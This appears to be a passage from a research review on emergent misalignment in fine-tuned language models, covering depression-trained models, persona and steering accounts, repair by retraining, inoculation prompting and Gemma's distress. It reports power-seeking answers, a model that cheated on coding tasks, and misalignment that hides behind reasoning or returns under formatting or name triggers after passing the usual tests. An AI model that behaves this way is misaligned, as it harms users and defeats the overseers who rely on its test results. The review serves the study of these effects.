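Tak and colleagues' steering results make it more plausible that an emotional state inside the network can influence choices, but Ho and colleagues found that emotional text in the context doesn't always do so. Neither study changed the models' weights, so neither can show whether training on choices creates such a state. Still, the results give reason to doubt that gloomy language and gloomy decisions always go together in a language model.

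### Similar prompts, similar changes

The broad effect might need neither a mood nor a persona. All prompts pass through the same weights, so training that changes a model's response to one prompt should also change its response to others that it represents in a similar way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this similarity before fine-tuning. For each test prompt q, they calculated

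d(q) = 1 − cos(h(q), c)

where h(q) is the original model's activation for the prompt and c is the average activation for the training prompts.

They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or harmful advice. The further a test prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, including some with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts.

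Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models shifted their activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts beforehand. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later alignment scores.

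Li and colleagues argue against the persona account. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data (−0.08 on average, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning). If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, the two patterns should have been similar. The misalignment directions also differed between datasets. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found after insecure-code training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

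Nadaf found that three separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had been trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions among bad-advice datasets, so the two results are compatible. Together they are evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all training data, but they don't rule out a persona that becomes more active on some prompts than on others.

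The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent, although the content stayed the same. If format matters in this way, answers to Milano and Marocco's questionnaires, which resemble the training format, could shift clearly even if open text changed less.

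In Milano and Marocco's experiment, the distances between models were larger on psychological stems than on factual ones, as this account predicts. But the psychological stems are also more open-ended. In three of the four datasets that Li and colleagues examined, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, so the effects of closeness and open-endedness are hard to separate.

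### What each account predicts

The table's predictions for embodied semantics follow from the argument about a shared state. Those in the other rows extend mechanisms from different experiments to Milano and Marocco's models.

| Account | Random-choice model | Factual stems | Depression compared with paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied semantics | No consistent state to represent, so no shift towards mood words | Little change in the facts | Different states and different words |
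| Steering vector | At most a push towards more even digits | The same push, but little visible change where one answer dominates | Two vectors, which may partly overlap |
| Persona | General drift, but no coherent new author | Correct facts, possibly in a changed tone | Two characters, perhaps with some shared negativity |
| Symptom network | No symptom is activated, so none spreads | Little change in the first word, possibly more in long answers | Depression spreads to related symptoms; no tested prediction for paranoia |
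| Similar prompts | Changes without a consistent mood, strongest on prompts like the scenarios | Less change the further a stem is from the scenarios | Each model changes most on prompts like its own data |

The published results do little to distinguish between these accounts. All of them are consistent with larger changes on psychological stems than on factual ones, and none implies that training on random digits would produce a coherent mood. The random-choice model's JSD of 0.15 would count against them only if much of it came from words such as "tired" and "alone", and the JSD doesn't show which words changed.

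Several of these accounts could be true at once. For example, a steering vector might activate a despondent persona, and two prompts might have similar representations because both already activate that persona slightly. The accounts differ mainly on whether the change is the same for every prompt or depends on the prompt, and whether it includes traits that the training never covered.

The first of these questions would be fairly easy to test in Qwen. Researchers could run the original and depression-trained models on a few hundred varied sentences and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The middle layers are the best place to start, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering this model towards unsafe answers worked best there. If the differences had nearly the same direction and length for every sentence, that would support the constant steering vector explanation.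 If they shrank or changed direction as the sentences became less like the scenarios, similarity between prompts would be the better explanation.

To test for a persona, researchers could ask the depression-trained model for things its scenarios never mentioned, such as a name for a boat or the plot of a detective story. People who didn't know which model had written the answers could then judge whether the author seemed despondent.

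Researchers could also add the average difference in activations to the original model's activations. If the model then completed "I feel" with "tired" and also chose the withdrawn options, a single direction would be enough to change both its language and its choices. Researchers could repeat this with the paranoia-trained model and compare the two directions to see how much of the change the two models share.

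## How long does the shift last, and what hides or removes it?

Milano and Marocco tested their models on new prompts once, straight after training. They had predicted that fine-tuning would produce more persistent behaviour than role-play, but they checked this only by comparing answers from fine-tuned and role-playing models. They did not follow the models through long conversations, train them further or try to reverse the shift.

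Removing the LoRA adapter undoes the shift, so the shift is hard to reverse only when a developer has merged the adapter into the weights and released only the merged model, or has since trained the model further. Experiments on other fine-tuned models suggest that later training can quickly remove most of such a shift. They also show that a shift can disappear from one kind of test while remaining in the weights.

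### Reasoning before the answer

The clearest example is Qwen3.5-9B, the second model in Kaplan's experiments with harmful medical advice. Unlike Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting turns this off, so he could test the same weights with and without reasoning. In the self-interest questions, the model could gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed, and an answer was acceptable only if the model declined. The first three rows of the table show the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

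| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 percent of its training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the change grew steadily as the share of harmful answers rose. Answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern. After training on 75 percent harmful data, Qwen gave harmful advice 2 percent of the time with reasoning on and 42 percent of the time with it off.

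For the last row, Kaplan measured how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement in the fully harmful version. This measure rose along with the change in Qwen's direct answers. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the activations about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. So a change in such a measure is evidence of harm only in comparison with a model trained on harmless data.

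A little reasoning hid most of the change. In one experiment with the 75 percent model, acceptable answers fell by 23 points without reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence, acceptable answers fell by 15 points. The benefit of this filler is uncertain, since it was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

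Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then giving a respectable answer, which happened in under 2 percent of replies. He suggests instead that training on direct answers mainly changed direct answers, or that reasoning lets the model's earlier safety training take effect again.

He also considers a ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the model trained on correct advice gave acceptable answers 96.6 percent of the time, which leaves little room to see small differences. A calculation with log-odds shows how much this could explain. Without reasoning, the acceptable rate fell from 87.8 to 57.4 percent in the 75 percent model, a change in log-odds of

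ln(0.574 / 0.426) − ln(0.878 / 0.122) ≈ −1.68

The same change starting from 96.6 percent would lower the rate to about 84 percent, a fall of 12 points, but Kaplan observed a fall of 1.2 points. The ceiling could therefore explain much of the gap between the two modes, but not why the rate barely changed with reasoning on.

A test that reads only the first token resembles Kaplan's condition without reasoning, so it should be good at detecting what training did to a model's direct responses. But it may exaggerate what users would see from a model that reasons before it answers. Milano and Marocco's two models have no separate reasoning phase, so reading their first token is reasonable. In a newer model with reasoning on, the first token would be part of the reasoning and might be an uninformative "Okay". A researcher would have to turn reasoning off or read the first token after the reasoning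 ends.

Training on single digits is an extreme case of training on direct answers. If Kaplan's first explanation is right, reasoning should considerably weaken the shift towards "tired", but it probably wouldn't remove the shift. Milano and Marocco used only maladaptive targets, and Kaplan's fully harmful model still fell 12 points with reasoning on.

### How little retraining it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how easily further training could repair a misaligned model. They took a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of secure code (about 120 examples), 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, a rate that came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps of health advice, the rate was 0.5 percent.

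The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where all the misaligned behaviours became rarer but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that data on the original subject reverses the harmful training more effectively, while data on another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

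The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful training, then added each one to the original GPT-4o to see its effect. One of the features with the strongest effects responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer.

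The feature became more active when 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. As in Kaplan's experiments, the activations changed before the answers did. Researchers who retrain a depression-trained model could therefore check whether features linked to despondent narrators have returned to their original level, as well as whether "tired" has become less likely.

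Healthy choices in the same scenarios and ordinary conversations seem worth comparing as repair data. If the OpenAI results carry over, training on conversations might restore the completion of "I feel" while the model still picks depressive options. Training on healthy choices should correct both, but it could also push the model too far the other way, since Milano and Marocco's adaptive-choice model gave "grateful" a probability of 0.40. The best time to stop training would be when the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original model is smallest, which may come before the probability of "tired" reaches its lowest point.

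The length of the repair examples can also distort the results. Rao and colleagues repeatedly misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of Milano and Marocco's models, with risky financial advice and realigned it with safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and another round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again, and they concluded that much of the apparent rapid repair had depended on length.

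A similar problem could arise if researchers used long conversations to repair a model trained on single digits, because the new data would differ from the old in length and format as well as mood. Training on healthy choices would avoid this because those targets are also single digits. Afterwards, researchers could train the model on depressive choices again and count the steps until "tired" returned. If it returned in fewer steps than it first took to appear, some effect of the original training would have survived the repair.

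### Shifts that remain in some contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a repaired model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. Misaligned answers to the usual eight questions almost disappeared. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training data. Misaligned answers were ten times as common with this prompt, at 0.41 percent.

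That rate is still very low. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, it amounts to about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one without the coding prompt. In the checkpoint the researchers examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The remaining misaligned answers are evidence that the repair was incomplete, but it removed nearly all of the effect.

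Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training left much more of the shift in place. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the coding prompt was used. Even with 90 percent insecure code, the rate on the plain questions stayed below 0.4 percent. The harmless examples seem to have affected when the model gives misaligned answers as much as whether it gives them.

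Clean data can create a conditional behaviour that the bad data alone does not produce. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model told to answer in German generated number sequences for a user named Michael. A second model trained only on those sequences still answered in English. But when the researchers added ordinary sequences generated for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael.

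For a depression-trained model, the cue most likely to bring back the shift is a list of four numbered options. After retraining on ordinary conversations, the model might complete "I feel" normally when the stem appears alone, but with "tired" when it follows a question about which of four paint colours to choose. The model could also keep getting severe scores on questionnaires in the same format after its open text had returned to normal. A test of repair should include stems alone, stems that follow a harmless multiple-choice question, and the original scenarios.

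The difference can be large in more realistic settings too. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Asking for the trait during training

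A developer can also try to limit the spread of a trait in advance. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, then left it out after training. In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every training example, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

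The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code rarely became misaligned more generally when the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although they still wrote insecure code. A specific instruction saying the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not work, so the effect depended on describing the trait.

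Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training data less surprising. If the prompt already leads the model to speak Spanish, training should do less to change how it speaks under other prompts.

This idea applies directly to Milano and Marocco's training, where the prompt explicitly told the model to select the maladaptive option. Let P be the total probability the model gives to the two maladaptive options. For the loss they used, the derivative with respect to each digit's logit is its probability minus 1 if it is the target, or minus 0 if it isn't. Adding the derivatives for the two maladaptive digits gives P − 1, so the initial push towards maladaptive choices has size

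1 − P

Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a chat model picks a maladaptive option 10 percent of the time under a neutral prompt and 95 percent of the time when told to. The training push, which is one minus the probability of that option, is 0.90 under the neutral prompt and 0.05 under the instruction, 18 times weaker. With the instruction, the model would already be doing most of what it is being trained to do, so there would be little pressure to change how it completes "I feel".

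Like the persona account, this theory predicts a larger shift after training with a neutral prompt. Milano and Marocco's models shifted despite the instruction, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because the instruction may have been weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that prompts work better as inoculation when they produce the trait more reliably in the model before fine-tuning. The paper's own prompts for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the model refused. A safety-trained Llama could likewise have resisted an instruction to choose a self-blaming option.

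Measuring P in the original models, with and without the instruction, would settle this before any new training. Researchers could then train one model with the instruction and one with a neutral prompt, and give both the stem "I feel" alone, after the instruction, and after an instruction to choose the healthy option. If the instruction acted as inoculation, the model trained with it should shift less than the other when the stem appears alone, but a clear shift might return when the instruction is added back.

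The third condition is needed because an opposite instruction can also bring a trait back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes it take on the identity of Adolf Hitler, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models behaved normally unless the question included a formatting cue from the training data. With the cue but no system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never gave Hitler as their name. When the training instruction was added, they gave it nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

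*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar using an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still led to misaligned answers. An instruction such as "Do not choose the maladaptive option" might therefore make a depression-trained model's text gloomier.

One promising improvement to inoculation is to show the model some examples without the trait under ordinary prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated the 5 percent of their training data that was free of the unwanted trait until it made up a quarter of the training. They paired these clean examples with varied prompts that didn't ask for the trait, and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. Across six combinations of model and trait, the trait appeared less often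 under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, though the models could still produce it on request.

In the depression experiment, this would mean using healthy targets with varied neutral prompts for a few scenarios, and depressive targets with the explicit instruction for the rest. If it worked, the model would make depressive choices when asked and otherwise write much as before. That would suit researchers who want to simulate a patient without making the assistant gloomy the rest of the time, and it would show that learning to make depressive choices need not change a model's ordinary language. The examples have to be sorted reliably, though. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that mislabelling examples of the unwanted trait as clean made the trait spread considerably more, while putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

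### Training a model out of distress

Google's Gemma models sometimes write as if in distress without having been trained to, so they offer a test in the opposite direction. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or higher in more than 70 percent of eight-round conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the eighth, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the frustration.

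The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm responses, mixed with ordinary instruction data. This did not reduce the distress, even on number puzzles. They then tried direct preference optimisation, the method that also refined Eeyore, using 280 pairs of a frustrated and a calm response to the same puzzle. For a calm response y⁺ and a frustrated response y⁻, the standard loss is

−ln σ(β [ln(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

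where P₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two ratios. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the two responses.

After one pass through the 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. The training used only number puzzles, but frustration also fell with factual questions, ordinary user requests, hostile users and longer conversations. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke negative emotions, Gemma's scores fell to about the level of Llama and Qwen models. Gemma did not get worse at mathematics, reasoning or understanding emotions.

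This is good evidence that narrow training can make a model's emotional tone calmer well beyond the training task. It also makes a shift towards gloom more plausible, but it doesn't show that training on digits can cause one, because Soligo and colleagues trained on whole written responses. Their supervised training failed, but supervised training might still affect mood. Milano and Marocco's supervised training already included a contrast between options, because with only four valid digits, making one more likely mostly makes the others less likely.

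The change in Gemma also seems to go beyond its choice of words. An internal measure of negative emotion fell even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all the layers, but training from layer 40 onwards did not work. Soligo and colleagues still warn that similar training might suppress the expression of distress in more capable models without changing the internal state behind it.

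However, the training was much better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the researchers had the calmer model continue the beginning of an extremely frustrated response, 38 percent of the continuations were still highly frustrated. That rate was lower than the original Gemma's but similar to that of the version before instruction tuning. None of the models they tested recovered consistently.

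A model doesn't always imitate the text already in a conversation, though. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before his questions to the unmodified Qwen, with reasoning on. The model gave no harmful medical advice and became no more self-interested, but it more often ran out of tokens before answering.

A depression-trained model that has been repaired could complete "I feel" normally at the start of a conversation and still produce gloomy text after a few despondent messages. To test this, researchers could give the original, depression-trained and repaired models the same opening paragraphs, some neutral and some bleak, and continue each conversation for 20 turns. If the repaired model's text returned to normal after the bleak openings as quickly as the original's did, the repair would probably hold in ordinary use.
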